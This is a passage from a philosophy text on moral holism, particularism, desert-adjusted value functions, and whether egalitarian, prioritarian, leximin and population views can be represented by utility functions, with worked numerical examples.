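So far the weights of reasons have been separate from the values of outcomes. Sher (2018) connects them in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons* by taking a fact's weight as a reason for an act to be the difference that learning the fact would make to how good the act looks. Schwarz explains in *Sher on the weight of reasons* why this needs some care. Learning that you will win the lottery raises the expected value of getting a coffee, because you would be rich when you drank it, but it is no reason to get a coffee. Sher therefore compares two acts. Learning that you will win raises the expected value of getting a coffee and of staying in the office by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

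Let D be the expected difference in value between acts A and B, with each possible state of the world weighted by its probability. The weight of a fact R as a reason for A over B is then:

w(R) = D given R − D

Suppose you can help Sam with some activity or leave him alone. Leaving him alone always has value 0, and helping him has the following values:

| | The activity is harmless | The activity humiliates people |
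|---|---|---|
| Sam would enjoy it | 4 | −20 |
| Sam would not enjoy it | 0 | −10 |

Let the four possibilities be equally likely. What is the weight of the fact that Sam would enjoy the activity?

1. If you know that the activity is harmless, D is the average of 4 and 0, which is 2. Learning that Sam would enjoy it raises D to 4, so his enjoyment has a weight of +2.
2. If you know that the activity humiliates people, D is the average of −20 and −10, which is −15. Learning that Sam would enjoy it lowers D to −20, so his enjoyment has a weight of −5.

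The same fact is a reason to help in one context and a reason not to help in the other, although the values in the table stay the same. This holism comes from the interaction term, which is −20 − 4 + 10 + 0 = −14. If the bottom right value were −24 instead of −10, the interaction term would be 0, and enjoyment would weigh +4 in both contexts. An ordinary utility function can therefore produce reasons that vary with context, so such variation is not by itself evidence that no utility function exists.

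Sher also proves that, in this model, the combined weight of two facts is the sum of their separate weights if learning either fact leaves the other's weight unchanged. Otherwise, we have to add the first fact's weight to the weight the second has once we know the first. Before you know anything about the activity, D is −6.5. Learning that it humiliates people changes D by −8.5, and then learning that Sam would enjoy it changes D by −5, for a total change of −13.5. Learning about his enjoyment first would have changed D by only −1.5, so adding the two initial weights would give −10 instead.

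Schwarz has doubts about the probabilities. If you are already nearly certain of a fact, learning it changes little, so in the model it can't be a weighty reason. But we are certain that murder is wrong, and its wrongness is a very weighty reason not to murder. Sher responds that the relevant probability is a special "deliberative" one, which for the wrongness of murder must be close to zero. Schwarz finds this bizarre, and he is right that it makes the model hard to apply, since we have to know the weights before we can choose the probabilities. But the derivation of holism doesn't depend on this part of the model. We could compare the value of helping if Sam would enjoy the activity with its value if he wouldn't, and ignore how likely his enjoyment is. The weights would then be +4 and −10, which still have opposite signs.

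### From holism to particularism

Dancy uses holism to support particularism, which has several versions. In Richard Holton's version, a principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Dancy argues that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles, though there may be some.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that holism doesn't support either version, because the effects of context may themselves follow rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives their example of Immanuel Kant. On their reading, Kant thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when it is consistent with the moral law and otherwise counts for nothing. This view is holist because happiness is a reason in some cases and not in others, yet it can be stated in one sentence. The table of promises and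 enjoyment and the example of Sam are both lists of such rules.

Dancy accepts that holism is logically consistent with principles, but says that if holism is true, any principles would be "cosmic accidents". If a reason can vary with any feature of its context, he sees no grounds for expecting the variations to fit a short list of rules. McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness just is non-malicious pleasure, it is no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious. So the inference from holism to particularism fails, but this doesn't show that there are principles. Dancy can still ask why we should assume that every reason comes with a finite list of the conditions under which it counts.

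Selim Berker argues that the notion of a reason depends on there being a finite rule for how reasons combine into a verdict. Without such a rule, he argues, we no longer understand what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of an act. Tucker similarly thinks that talk of weight makes sense only if weights are stable once we fix a limited number of contextual features. Both arguments challenge particularists who talk about weights, though a particularist could respond by giving up the metaphor of weight.

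Schroeder's *holism, weight, and undercutting* explains why exceptions seem endless without supposing that morality lacks rules. Suppose you see Tom leave the library with a book under his shirt, which gives you a good reason to believe that he stole it. If Tom has an identical twin, many philosophers think you no longer have any reason to believe this. But if he were one of identical triplets, it would be even worse to conclude that Tom is the thief, so you must still have some reason in the twin case. The twin therefore attenuates the reason rather than disabling it. Schroeder adds that when we call something a reason, we usually mean a fairly weighty one, which requires that nothing attenuates it too much. No partial description of the world can guarantee this, just as none can guarantee that all swans are white, because there might be a black swan somewhere else. Endless possible exceptions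 therefore no more show that morality lacks rules than they show that swans can't be generalized about.

### A function that nobody can state

Even if McKeever and Ridge are wrong and particularism is true, there may still be a function from cases to moral verdicts. Most particularists and their opponents agree that two cases can't differ morally without differing in some other way. If so, a complete description of a case determines its moral verdict, which is all such a function requires. The encyclopedia reports general agreement that this function doesn't count as a principle. It may be an enormous list of cases, full of irrelevant detail, that explains nothing.

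The true moral function may also be impossible to state. Every rule that we can write down is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so we can list all the rules, starting with the shortest. We can then take an endless list of possible cases and assign each one a verdict of "right" or "wrong", so that the verdict on the first case differs from the first rule's, the verdict on the second case differs from the second rule's, and so on. The resulting function differs from every rule on the list, so no finite rule states it. This is Cantor's argument again, and it shows that only countably many of the uncountably many functions are codifiable, meaning that they can be stated in finitely many words. It doesn't show that the true moral function is uncodifiable. That function wasn't chosen at random, so we can't infer that it is probably uncodifiable just because most functions are,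 and the functions that scientists discover are all codifiable.

A ranking can be representable, meaning that it has a utility function, without being codifiable. For example, an endless series of pairs of outcomes might be ranked so that both members of each pair are better than both members of the next, with no statable pattern to which member of a pair is better. This ranking is complete and transitive and covers only countably many outcomes, so it has a utility function. The lexical ranking of suffering and pleasure, by contrast, is easy to state but has no utility function.

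| | Codifiable | Not codifiable |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a utility function** | Fewer lies first, then more welfare | The patternless series of pairs |
| **Has no utility function** | Less suffering first, then more pleasure, both continuous | Less suffering first, with a yes-or-no tie-breaker whose better answer varies without pattern from one level of suffering to the next |

A particularist who ranked the pairs could therefore accept that a utility function represents her ranking, and deny only that anyone could write it down.

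## How does desert enter a value function?

Several philosophers have tried to specify how one feature of context, desert, changes the value of welfare, which is how good a person's life is for her. They start from the claim that it is better when people get what they deserve. Suppose Smith and Jones each deserve 25 units of welfare. In one world they get 25 each, and in another Smith gets 50 and Jones gets nothing. The total is 50 in both, so a theory that only adds up welfare ranks the two worlds as equally good. A theory that takes account of desert can rank the first world higher, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* explains.

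On such a theory, how much a person's welfare adds to the value of the world depends on what that person deserves. Ten units of welfare make Smith's life ten units better for him whether or not he deserves them, but they may make the world worse if he deserves to suffer.

### Multiplying by desert or measuring the fit

The simplest formula multiplies a person's welfare, w, by the welfare she deserves, d. If Smith deserves 10 units, Jones deserves 20, and neither has anything yet, giving 10 units to Smith adds 100 to the total value and giving them to Jones adds 200. This seems plausible when neither has anything, but giving Jones the next 10 units would still add more value even if he already had 100, five times what he deserves. The results are even worse for people who deserve to suffer. Someone who deserves −10 and gets −10 contributes +100, and if his suffering doubles he contributes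 +200, so under this formula no amount of suffering would be too much for him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore considers a formula that takes a person's welfare, w, and subtracts the misfit |w − d|, its distance from the welfare they deserve, d. Ten more units for Jones now add nothing, because the extra misfit cancels the extra welfare. Ten more for Smith add 20, because they also reduce the misfit by ten.

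We can also give the misfit more or less weight. Suppose we multiply it by k. Below the deserved level, each extra unit of welfare adds 1 + k. Above it, each extra unit adds 1 − k, which is a gain if k is less than 1 and a loss if k is more than 1. As an illustration, let k be 2:

value = w − 2|w − d|

| | Deserves 10 | Deserves −10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Has 10** | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 40 = −30 |
| **Has −10** | −10 − 40 = −50 | −10 − 0 = −10 |

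Being happy rather than unhappy adds 60 to the value of the deserving person's life and subtracts 20 from the value of the undeserving person's. The interaction term is therefore 80. As with happiness and virtue on Kant's view, no change of scale can turn these values into a sum of separate contributions from welfare and desert. The formula still assigns a number to every case, so it is a utility function for a ranking on which happiness improves one life and worsens the other.

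Setting k to 2 is optional. If k is 1/2, happiness adds 30 for the deserving person and 10 for the undeserving one, which may suit people who think that desert matters but that suffering never makes the world better.

### A separate value or an adjustment

Skarsaune (2019), in *Deservingness Transfers*, distinguishes two kinds of theory. Some, such as those of Shelly Kagan and Thomas Hurka, treat getting what one deserves as a separate good alongside welfare. Others, such as those of Fred Feldman, Erik Carlson and Bradford Skow, use desert to modify the value of welfare.

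In *The Geometry of Desert* (2012), Kagan draws graphs with a person's welfare on the horizontal axis and its value "from the perspective of desert" on the vertical axis. Each graph looks like a mountain. It peaks at the level of welfare the person deserves and falls on both sides, because getting too much departs from desert just as getting too little does. The graphs leave out the value of welfare as such. If a mildly virtuous person is enormously happy, that is bad from the perspective of desert, but Kagan also counts the value of the happiness itself, which makes the situation good overall.

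The two sides of the mountain can have different slopes. Kagan thinks that if someone deserves to be happy, too little welfare is worse than too much by the same amount, but that if someone deserves to suffer, too much welfare is worse. The mountain therefore tilts as the deserved level rises, which he compares to the swing of a bell. In *Desert*, Hurka also makes the peak twice as high for someone twice as virtuous, since giving a saint her due seems better than giving a slightly virtuous person his. His curves are below zero where a person has neither pleasure nor pain, so leaving virtue unrewarded is positively bad. A pain that is good when a mildly vicious person suffers it can be bad when a horribly vicious person does, because it is far less than he deserves.

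The one-value and two-value accounts of desert can give the same total, as with the rival accounts of cruelty. In the illustration, the undeserving happy life is worth −30, which we can treat as one adjusted value or as +10 for happiness and −40 for misfit. Hurka prefers two values because deserved pain still calls for regret, which is also why he favours Moore's account of such pain. Arrhenius replies in *Desert as Fit* that our attitudes can also respond to what is good or bad for people. Someone who recognises only the adjusted value can then still regret the pain because it is bad for the person who suffers it.

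### Merit and fit in Feldman's theory

In the 1990s, Feldman proposed adjusting the value of each pleasure and pain for desert and then adding up the results. On this view, a pleasure is better if the person deserves pleasure and less good if she deserves pain. A pain is worse if she deserves pleasure and less bad if she deserves pain.

But Feldman also says that if a person deserves 100 units of pleasure and receives only 1, her life has a value of −49. He values a life with one unit of fully deserved pleasure at 2. So if her pleasure stays at 1 and her desert rises from 1 to 100, the value of her life falls from 2 to −49, although his own principle about pleasure requires it to rise.

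Arrhenius credits Ingmar Persson with the diagnosis that Feldman switches between two ideas. On the merit idea, a pleasure is worth more the more deserving its recipient is. On the fit idea, value depends on how close people come to getting what they deserve. A tiny reward for a saint scores well on merit and badly on fit. No function can follow both ideas here, because it would have to put the saint's life both above and below the life of someone who deserves 1 and gets 1. No ranking could do that either, so the inconsistency is in Feldman's claims, not in expressing them as numbers.

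Arrhenius keeps the idea of fit, making the value of a life equal to its welfare plus a fit value that meets two conditions. Among people who deserve the same amount, fit value always rises as the gap between what they get and what they deserve shrinks. And narrowing a wide gap by one unit adds more than narrowing a small gap by one unit. Suppose two people each deserve 10, one has 3 and the other has 0, and we can hand out 3 more units. The person with 0 has the wider gap, so 3 each is better than 6 and 0. Arrhenius proves that an equal division of any fixed total is best among equally deserving people. The illustrative formula doesn't favor the equal division. It gives both divisions a total of −22, because narrowing a gap by one unit adds the same amount however wide the gap is.

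### Skow's function

Even with these conditions, there are many functions to choose from. Skow (2011), in *How to adjust utility for desert*, calls this an embarrassment of riches, since too many functions fit the qualitative ideas about desert, and he selects one to defend. It covers cases in which w and d are both positive, and we can write it as

value = k × d × ln[(e/2)(1 + w/d)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and k is a constant, set to 1 here, that converts units of welfare into units of value. If a person gets exactly what she deserves, w/d is 1, the expression in square brackets equals e, and its logarithm is 1, so her life contributes d. Unlike Kagan's graphs, the function has no peak. More welfare always adds value, but at a declining rate.

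That rate is d/(w + d), which depends only on what proportion of her desert the person has received. This is an advantage over Carlson's theory, on which a life is worth d + (w − d)^a if the person has more than she deserves and d − (d − w)^b if she has less, where a is between 0 and 1 and b is greater than 1. Suppose one person has 1 of the 2 units she deserves and another has 99 of 100. On Carlson's theory, an extra unit adds exactly 1 in either case. Arrhenius objects that the first person should get the unit, because she has half of what she deserves while the second has nearly all of it. Skow's function gives this result, adding about 0.58 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

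The objection assumes that "half of what she deserves" makes sense, which requires a ratio scale for desert as well as for welfare. Arrhenius (2007), in *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice*, admits that he knows of nobody who has shown how to construct one, and he calls this a very weak spot in existing theories. The problem is specific to these formulas, because a ranking of whole outcomes could still have a utility function even if desert could only be ranked.

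### Changing what people deserve

If the value of an outcome depends on both welfare and desert, we can change it by changing either. On Carlson's theory, a person who has a welfare of 10 and deserves 10 contributes 10, but she would contribute less if she deserved 20. We could then improve the world by making her less virtuous, which Arrhenius finds "quite shattering" for the theory. The illustrative formula has the same fault, since her contribution would drop from 10 to −10 if she deserved 20. Skow's function avoids it, because at any fixed level of welfare a more deserving person contributes more.

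Skarsaune's objection applies to Skow's function too. Happy Nasty and Unhappy Nice are stranded on an island, and we can't affect their welfare. We can, however, get an improving book to Happy Nasty, though a corrupting book will then unavoidably reach Unhappy Nice. He will become slightly more virtuous and she slightly less. Suppose that his deserved welfare rises from 1 to 2 and hers falls from 10 to 9. Skow's function then gives:

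| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Nasty (welfare 10) | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Unhappy Nice (welfare 1) | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Total | 6.7 | 7.9 |

The transfer of deservingness adds about 1.2 in value, while sending Unhappy Nice a first aid kit that raised her welfare from 1 to 2 would add only about 0.9. Skarsaune thinks it is perverse to respond to virtuous people's suffering by making them less virtuous, and even more perverse to prefer this to helping them.

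The objection is hard to avoid, because it doesn't depend on the details of the function. If we exchanged the two people's welfare completely, the virtuous person would be happy and the vicious person unhappy. If we exchanged their characters instead, the result would be the same except for which person is which. Any ranking that depends only on how much welfare each person has and deserves, and not on who they are, must treat the two exchanges as equally good. This argument doesn't use any numbers, so giving up the utility function would not avoid the objection.

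Richard Arneson suggests avoiding the problem by denying that we can affect how deserving other people are. On his account, desert depends only on the part of a person's conscientiousness that comes from their own uncaused free will. Skarsaune replies that a conscientious Nazi could then deserve more than a spontaneously kind man who never thinks about right and wrong.

A more natural response is to consider how people became as virtuous as they are. Suppose we subtract 5 whenever somebody deliberately makes another person less virtuous. The transfer then yields 2.9 instead of 7.9, which is worse than doing nothing. But Skarsaune has another case, in which nobody corrupts anyone. If some children are naturally cheerful and others gloomy, the theory implies that teachers should concentrate their moral education on the cheerful ones, so that the people who will be happy anyway will also deserve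 their happiness.

Someone could also accept that the transfer improves the outcome but insist that making it is wrong. Skarsaune doubts that a consequentialist, who thinks that right acts are those with the best outcomes, can make this one exception without making many others. This is a serious difficulty for consequentialists who want to include desert, but it isn't evidence that the correct ranking of outcomes lacks a utility function. Each of these responses either keeps the ranking or replaces it with another that a utility function can also represent.

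### Comparing people's deserts

So far, the value of an outcome has been a sum over people. Value is non-additive within each life, where welfare and desert interact, but we can calculate each life's contribution without knowing about anyone else's. Hurka calls this kind of desert individualistic. He thinks there is also a holistic kind, often called comparative desert, which concerns the pattern across people.

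Suppose A and B are equally virtuous and both have less than they deserve, but B has more than A. The individualistic principle implies that reducing B to A's level only makes things worse. Hurka also accepts the holistic principle, which implies that the reduction is an improvement in one respect, because it removes a disproportion. He doesn't rely on the holistic principle alone, because it doesn't apply to a single person and implies that, for equally virtuous people, one unit of pleasure each is as good as a thousand each.

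The holistic principle also needs careful wording. If A is twice as virtuous as B, the best pattern gives A twice as much pleasure. But under a crude rule of proportion, it would be equally good for A to suffer twice as much pain as B, which Hurka treats as the worst possible pattern. He gives perfect proportion a value of 5 and its exact reverse −10, and scores other distributions by how far they are from each. On Kagan's different measure, comparative desert is satisfied when everyone is equally far below the peak of their own mountain.

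We can add a simple comparative term to the illustrative formula. Let A and B both deserve 10, and subtract the difference between their levels of welfare from the total:

| | B has 4 | B has 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A has 4** | −8 − 8 = −16 | −8 + 4 − 4 = −8 |
| **A has 8** | 4 − 8 − 4 = −8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Raising B from 4 to 8 adds 8 if A has 4, but 16 if A has 8, so B's contribution depends partly on what A has. If we subtract four times the difference instead, the two unequal outcomes are worth −20 each. Raising B then makes the outcome worse if A has 4 and better if A has 8, so no change of scale could turn the values into a sum over the two people. Numbers can still represent the order of the four outcomes.

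Comparative desert may not be all that matters in distribution. Malcai and Segev (2024), in *The Imperialism of Desert*, imagine two decent people who each have and deserve 500 units of welfare. One of them starts feeding starving sea turtles and deserves more with every good deed, while the total available stays at 1,000. If both must fall short of what they deserve by the same amount, then once she deserves 1,500, she should get everything and the other person nothing. Malcai and Segev think this is wrong and that equality or priority for the worse off must also count. But they also see the appeal of Kagan's opposite view, that a sinner who already has more than he deserves has no claim to further benefits just because a saint is better off.

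## Do equality and priority for the worst off rule out a utility function?

Someone can care about how welfare is distributed without thinking that some people deserve more than others. Suppose two equally deserving people could have 10 units of welfare each, or one could have 4 and the other 18. The second distribution, (4, 18), has the larger total, but many people think (10, 10) is better.

They may think so for either of two reasons. Weber explains in *Should Desert Replace Equality?* that equality is comparative, so an egalitarian objects to the gap between 4 and 18. A prioritarian instead thinks that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, so she would give the same weight to helping the person at 4 even if nobody else existed.

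### Four views of two distributions

Assume that we can measure people's welfare and compare it between them, and that the same people exist whatever we do. Four views then rank the distributions as follows:

- **Total welfare** adds up everyone's welfare.
- **A prioritarian sum** adds up the square roots. Going from 4 to 5 adds 0.24 to the sum, but going from 18 to 19 adds only 0.12.
- **A rank-weighted sum** multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that depends on her position. Let the weights be 5 for the worst off, 3 for the next and 1 for the third.
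- **Maximin** considers only the welfare of the worst-off person.

| View | (10, 10) | (4, 18) | A sum over people? | Separable between people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 20 | 22 | Yes, of welfare | Yes |
| Prioritarian sum | 6.32 | 6.24 | Yes, of transformed welfare | Yes |
| Rank-weighted sum | 80 | 74 | No | No |
| Maximin | 10 | 4 | No | No |

Each formula assigns a number to every distribution, so all four views have utility functions, including the three that prefer the equal distribution. The prioritarian sum is not additive in welfare, but each person's contribution to it still depends only on her own welfare. Under the last two views, a person's contribution also depends on how well off other people are.

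The views also differ in how much information about welfare they require. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, point out that adding up welfare requires only that we can compare one person's gain with another's loss. A prioritarian who adds up square roots must also say which level of welfare is really zero. If we move the zero so that everyone's number rises by 21, the distributions become (31, 31) and (25, 39). Their square roots add up to 11.14 and 11.24, so the unequal distribution now ranks higher. The other three views give the same verdicts as before.

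### How rank weights break separability

The problem with calling the rank-weighted view a sum is clear with three people but hard to see with only two. Suppose we must choose between (4, 6) and (3, 8) for two of the three people, and nothing we do affects the third.

| The third person has | (4, 6) for the other two | (3, 8) for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×0 + 3×4 + 1×6 = 18 | 5×0 + 3×3 + 1×8 = 17 |
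| 10 | 5×4 + 3×6 + 1×10 = 48 | 5×3 + 3×8 + 1×10 = 49 |

Moving from (4, 6) to (3, 8) takes 1 unit from the worse off of the two people and gives 2 to the other. If the third person is at the bottom, the two people's weights are 3 and 1, so the loss counts for 3 and the gain for 2, and (4, 6) is better. If the third person is at the top, the weights are 5 and 3, so the loss counts for 5 and the gain for 6, and (3, 8) is better. The comparison reverses because the third person's rank changes. Raising the third person from 0 to 2 would leave everyone's rank the same, and (4, 6) would still be better, by 28 to 27.

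The ranking of the two options reverses, so no change of scale can turn this view into a sum over people. We can still write it as a sum of weights times welfare, just as a conditionalist can make the values of the parts of a cruel act add up to the right total. But each person's term then depends on how well off everyone else is.

### Why separability and continuity give a sum

Debreu's theorem about separable attributes, from *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, also applies to people. Its main technical condition is continuity, which means, roughly, that a small enough change in people's welfare can't overturn a strict preference. If at least three people's welfare matters, a complete, transitive and continuous ranking is strongly separable (the order of distributions within a group never depends on people outside it) if and only if it has a utility function of the form

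v = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂) + … + fₙ(wₙ)

where w₁ is the first person's welfare, and so on. If the ranking is impartial between people, we can use the same function f for everyone.

W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that, under similar conditions, if two overlapping groups are separable, so are their union, their overlap and the part of each that lies outside the other. For an impartial ranking, we therefore need to check only one pair of people rather than every group. If other people's welfare never affects how we rank distributions between those two, the whole ranking is a sum. Anyone who rejects the sum must accept reversals like the one in the table or give up one of the other conditions.

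The theorem needs a third person because separability is too easy to satisfy with two. The rank-weighted view passes the test for two people, since a gain to either one is always an improvement. But it still isn't a sum. With weights of 5 and 3:

1. The distributions (0, 10) and (3, 5) both get 30. If the value were a sum of f for the first person and g for the second, then f(0) + g(10) = f(3) + g(5).
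2. The distributions (3, 15) and (6, 10) both get 60, so f(3) + g(15) = f(6) + g(10).
3. Adding these equations and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves f(0) + g(15) = f(6) + g(5). The distributions (0, 15) and (6, 5) should therefore be equally good, but they get 45 and 43.

The Thomsen condition requires such ties to combine in this way. It is named after the mathematician whose geometrical result Debreu used. A component is solvable if we can adjust it to make up for differences in other components. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that the proof of a sum needs at least three solvable components if we assume only separability, but two are enough if we add the Thomsen condition.

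### Broome on equality and levelling down

Broome uses separability to define the disagreement between prioritarians and egalitarians. Both accept the Pigou-Dalton condition, which says that transferring welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the total stays the same and they don't swap places. Broome counts a view as prioritarian if it is also impartial, strongly separable and favourable to gains for anyone. A view that meets the other conditions but isn't strongly separable is what Derek Parfit calls egalitarian. For continuous rankings of welfare distributions among at least three people, the prioritarian views are therefore exactly those that rank by the sum of f(welfare) across people, for some function f that rises ever more slowly as welfare increases.

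Parfit's main argument for prioritarianism was the levelling-down objection. Suppose we reduce (4, 9) to (4, 4). Nobody gains, but an egalitarian seems committed to saying that the change improves things in one respect, because it removes an inequality. Weber reports Larry Temkin's reply that an outcome can be better in some respect without being better for anyone.

Broome's reply is more surprising, because he denies that the objection distinguishes the two kinds of view. He considers a function that multiplies people's welfare in pairs and adds the products. For three people with positive welfare, it is

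v = w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃

This view isn't separable. If the third person has 1, the function ranks (5, 5) above (2, 9) by 35 to 29, but if the third person has 10, it ranks (2, 9) higher by 128 to 125. Yet lowering somebody's welfare never raises any of the terms, so the formula gives no reason to think that levelling down is good in any respect. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) makes a similar point about rank-weighted views. They give everyone's welfare a positive weight, so a loss to the best off is still bad, though less bad than the same loss to someone else.

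Broome also argues that prioritarians can measure the badness of inequality as easily as egalitarians can, by subtracting the value of a distribution from its total welfare. On the square-root view, (4, 9) has a total of 13 and a value of 5, a difference of 8. Levelling down to (4, 4) gives a total of 8 and a value of 4, so the supposed badness of inequality halves to 4.

This measure is poor because it assigns a badness of 4 to a distribution with no inequality. A better measure supports Broome's conclusion. On the square-root view, (4, 9) is as good as (6.25, 6.25), which has a total of 12.5, so inequality wastes 0.5 of the 13 units in (4, 9). Levelling down to (4, 4) removes this waste but makes the outcome much worse overall.

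A prioritarian can answer that she doesn't care about this waste, which merely results from giving priority to the worse off. That may be a real difference in explanation, like the difference between Moore's account of cruelty and the conditional account. But separability is a feature of the ranking, and a disagreement about what explains the ranking can't show that the ranking should be separable. Broome's own argument for separability relies on a theorem about risk by John Harsanyi.

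Separability also has a practical attraction. Blackorby and colleagues note that if a change affects only one group, such as a country or a generation, a separable view lets us evaluate it without knowing how well off anyone else is. Without separability, we might need to know about people in the distant past to choose between two policies for the future.

### Maximin and leximin

Maximin and the related rule leximin show that separability and having a utility function are independent. Maximin has a utility function, the welfare of the worst-off person, but it isn't separable. If a third person has 0, it ranks (4, 6) and (3, 8) as equally good, because the minimum is 0 either way. If the third person has 10, it ranks (4, 6) higher.

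Maximin also ignores everyone except the worst off. Doubling everyone else's welfare would not count as an improvement, nor would a transfer from the best-off person to someone in the middle. Leximin corrects this by breaking ties. If the worst-off people in two distributions are equally well off, it compares the next worst off, and so on. Broome notes that Amartya Sen introduced leximin in 1970 while discussing maximin, which Sen attributed to John Rawls. Broome adds that Parfit thinks leximin is closer to what Rawls believed.

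Unlike maximin, leximin is separable. It compares two distributions by counting how many people each has at each level of welfare and finding the lowest level at which the counts differ. The distribution with fewer people at that level is better. If we add a person who has the same welfare in both distributions, both counts at her level go up by one, so the lowest level at which the counts differ stays the same, and so does the ranking.

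But if welfare is continuous, leximin has no utility function. Suppose it had one, u, for distributions between two people:

1. For every level of welfare a, the distribution (a, a + 2) is better than (a, a + 1), because the worst-off people are level and the other person has more. There is therefore an interval on the number line from u(a, a + 1) up to u(a, a + 2).
2. Take any higher level b. The worst-off person in (b, b + 1) has more than the worst-off person in (a, a + 2), so (b, b + 1) is better, however small the difference between a and b. The whole interval for b lies above the whole interval for a.
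3. As with the lexical ranking of suffering and pleasure, there are too few fractions to give each interval its own, so u can't exist.

This doesn't contradict Debreu's theorem about sums, because leximin isn't continuous. Under leximin, (4 + t, 5) is better than (4, 100) for every positive t, however small, but (4, 5) is worse than (4, 100).

The result also depends on welfare being continuous. If welfare comes only in whole units and there are n people, we can represent leximin by the sum of −(n + 1)^(−w) over everyone's welfare levels w, which is an extreme form of prioritarianism. A one-unit loss to one person then outweighs any gains to people who are better off. For two people, (1, 1) gets −1/3 − 1/3, or about −0.67, while (0, 100) gets just below −1.

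Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, proves a general result that covers both leximin for two people and a view that gives equality much less weight. Suppose someone ranks distributions by total welfare and breaks exact ties in favor of the more equal one. She thinks (10, 10) is better than (9, 11), but she would choose (9, 11.001) over either. Her ranking has no utility function when welfare is continuous, but the square-root view has one, even though it permits losses in total welfare for the sake of the worse off. Whether a view has a utility function is therefore a poor guide to how much weight it gives equality.

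| | Has a utility function | Has none when welfare is continuous |
|---|---|---|
| **Separable between people** | Total welfare; sum of square roots | Leximin |
| **Not separable** | Rank-weighted sum; maximin | Maximin, with ties broken by total welfare |

The last example combines both failures. With two people it is the same as leximin, so no utility function represents it. If a third person has 0, it ranks (3, 8) above (4, 6) because the total is larger, but if that person has 10, it ranks (4, 6) higher because the worst-off person has 4 instead of 3.

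### Averages in changing populations

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average welfare. If the number of people is fixed, it gives the same ranking as total welfare, so it is just as separable. But it is no longer separable if our choices affect how many people exist.

*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) gives an example in which ten people have a welfare of 10 each. We can add one person with a welfare of −1, which makes the average 99/11 = 9, or two people with 1 each, which makes it 102/12 = 8.5. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks adding the one bad life above adding the two good ones. If the original ten had 0 each, the averages would be about −0.09 and 0.17, and the ranking would reverse.

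This dependence leads to the Egyptology objection, which Jeff McMahan first raised and Parfit illustrated with ancient Egypt. The welfare of ancient Egyptians seems irrelevant to whether it is good to have a child today, but it affects the average. Kalle Grill tries to avoid the objection by averaging welfare within each generation and adding up the averages. Tarsney and colleagues reply that a person in ancient Mesoamerica would still need to know about the Egyptians of her own time, whom she could never meet.

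Worse, Grill's view can favour a change that harms everyone. Suppose the first generation consists of two people with 10 and 6, and the second of one person with 2. The averages are 8 and 2, for a total of 10. If the person with 6 is instead born in the second generation and everyone loses 1 unit, the first generation has 9, the second has 5 and 1, and the averages add up to 9 + 3 = 12. This objection seems decisive, but it has no bearing on whether a utility function exists, because Grill's formula is one.

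Tarsney and colleagues think some failures of separability are less implausible than this. Someone might care about inequality only between people who trade with one another or belong to the same political community. Whether it is good to have a child could then depend on how well off the child's neighbours will be, which seems much more relevant than the welfare of the pharaohs.

### When non-additive views behave like sums

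Tarsney and Thomas prove that many non-additive views give nearly the same verdicts as additive ones if there is a large enough background population, meaning people or animals whose number and welfare stay the same whatever we choose. For average utilitarianism, the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose N background individuals have an average welfare of c, and we add k people whose welfare totals T. The average changes by

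(T − ck) / (N + k)

If N is huge, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the option with the largest T − ck ranks highest. This is critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed level c from each person's welfare and adds up the results.

For example, suppose we can create either one person with a welfare of 10 or a hundred people with a welfare of 1 each. If nobody else exists, average utilitarianism prefers the one person, because the average is then 10 rather than 1. If N other people exist with an average welfare of 0, the new averages are 10/(N + 1) and 100/(N + 100). These are equal when N is 10. When N is larger, average utilitarianism prefers the hundred people, as total utilitarianism does for any N.

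Views that subtract a penalty for inequality from total or average welfare change in a similar way. In a huge population, a few extra lives barely alter the overall distribution of welfare, so how much a new life adds to inequality depends almost entirely on how its welfare compares with that distribution. We can therefore assign each level of welfare a contribution and add these up. If the view always favours gains and never opposes transfers to the worse off, the result is a form of prioritarianism.

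If the weights in a rank-weighted view level off above zero, the view approaches total welfare, as long as nobody we add is worse off than everyone in the background. But Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber defend weights that keep shrinking by a constant factor. Suppose each weight is half the one before, and ten people in the background have 100 each. Adding two people with 99 each is then better than adding one with 98 and one with 1,000, because one extra unit for the worse off of the new people outweighs 901 extra units for the other.

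As the background population grows, this view, which has a utility function but isn't separable, approaches a version of leximin that is separable but has no utility function. That version also covers changes in population size. Tarsney and Thomas regard some of its implications as crazy. For example, it implies that adding someone at welfare level 99.9 makes the world worse if two people at 99 and ten at 100 already exist.

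Are real background populations large enough for these results to matter? Tarsney and Thomas estimate conservatively that 100 billion wild mammals were alive at any time in the past 66 million years and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ people alive today. They then consider how much the present generation should sacrifice to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent future generations from existing. They assume 10¹⁰ present people with a welfare of 1, 10¹⁷ possible future people with a welfare of 2, a background average of 0, and a 50% risk. If we rank risky options by their expected average welfare, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk is worth the following sacrifice:

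| Size of the background population | Worthwhile loss of welfare per present person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 |

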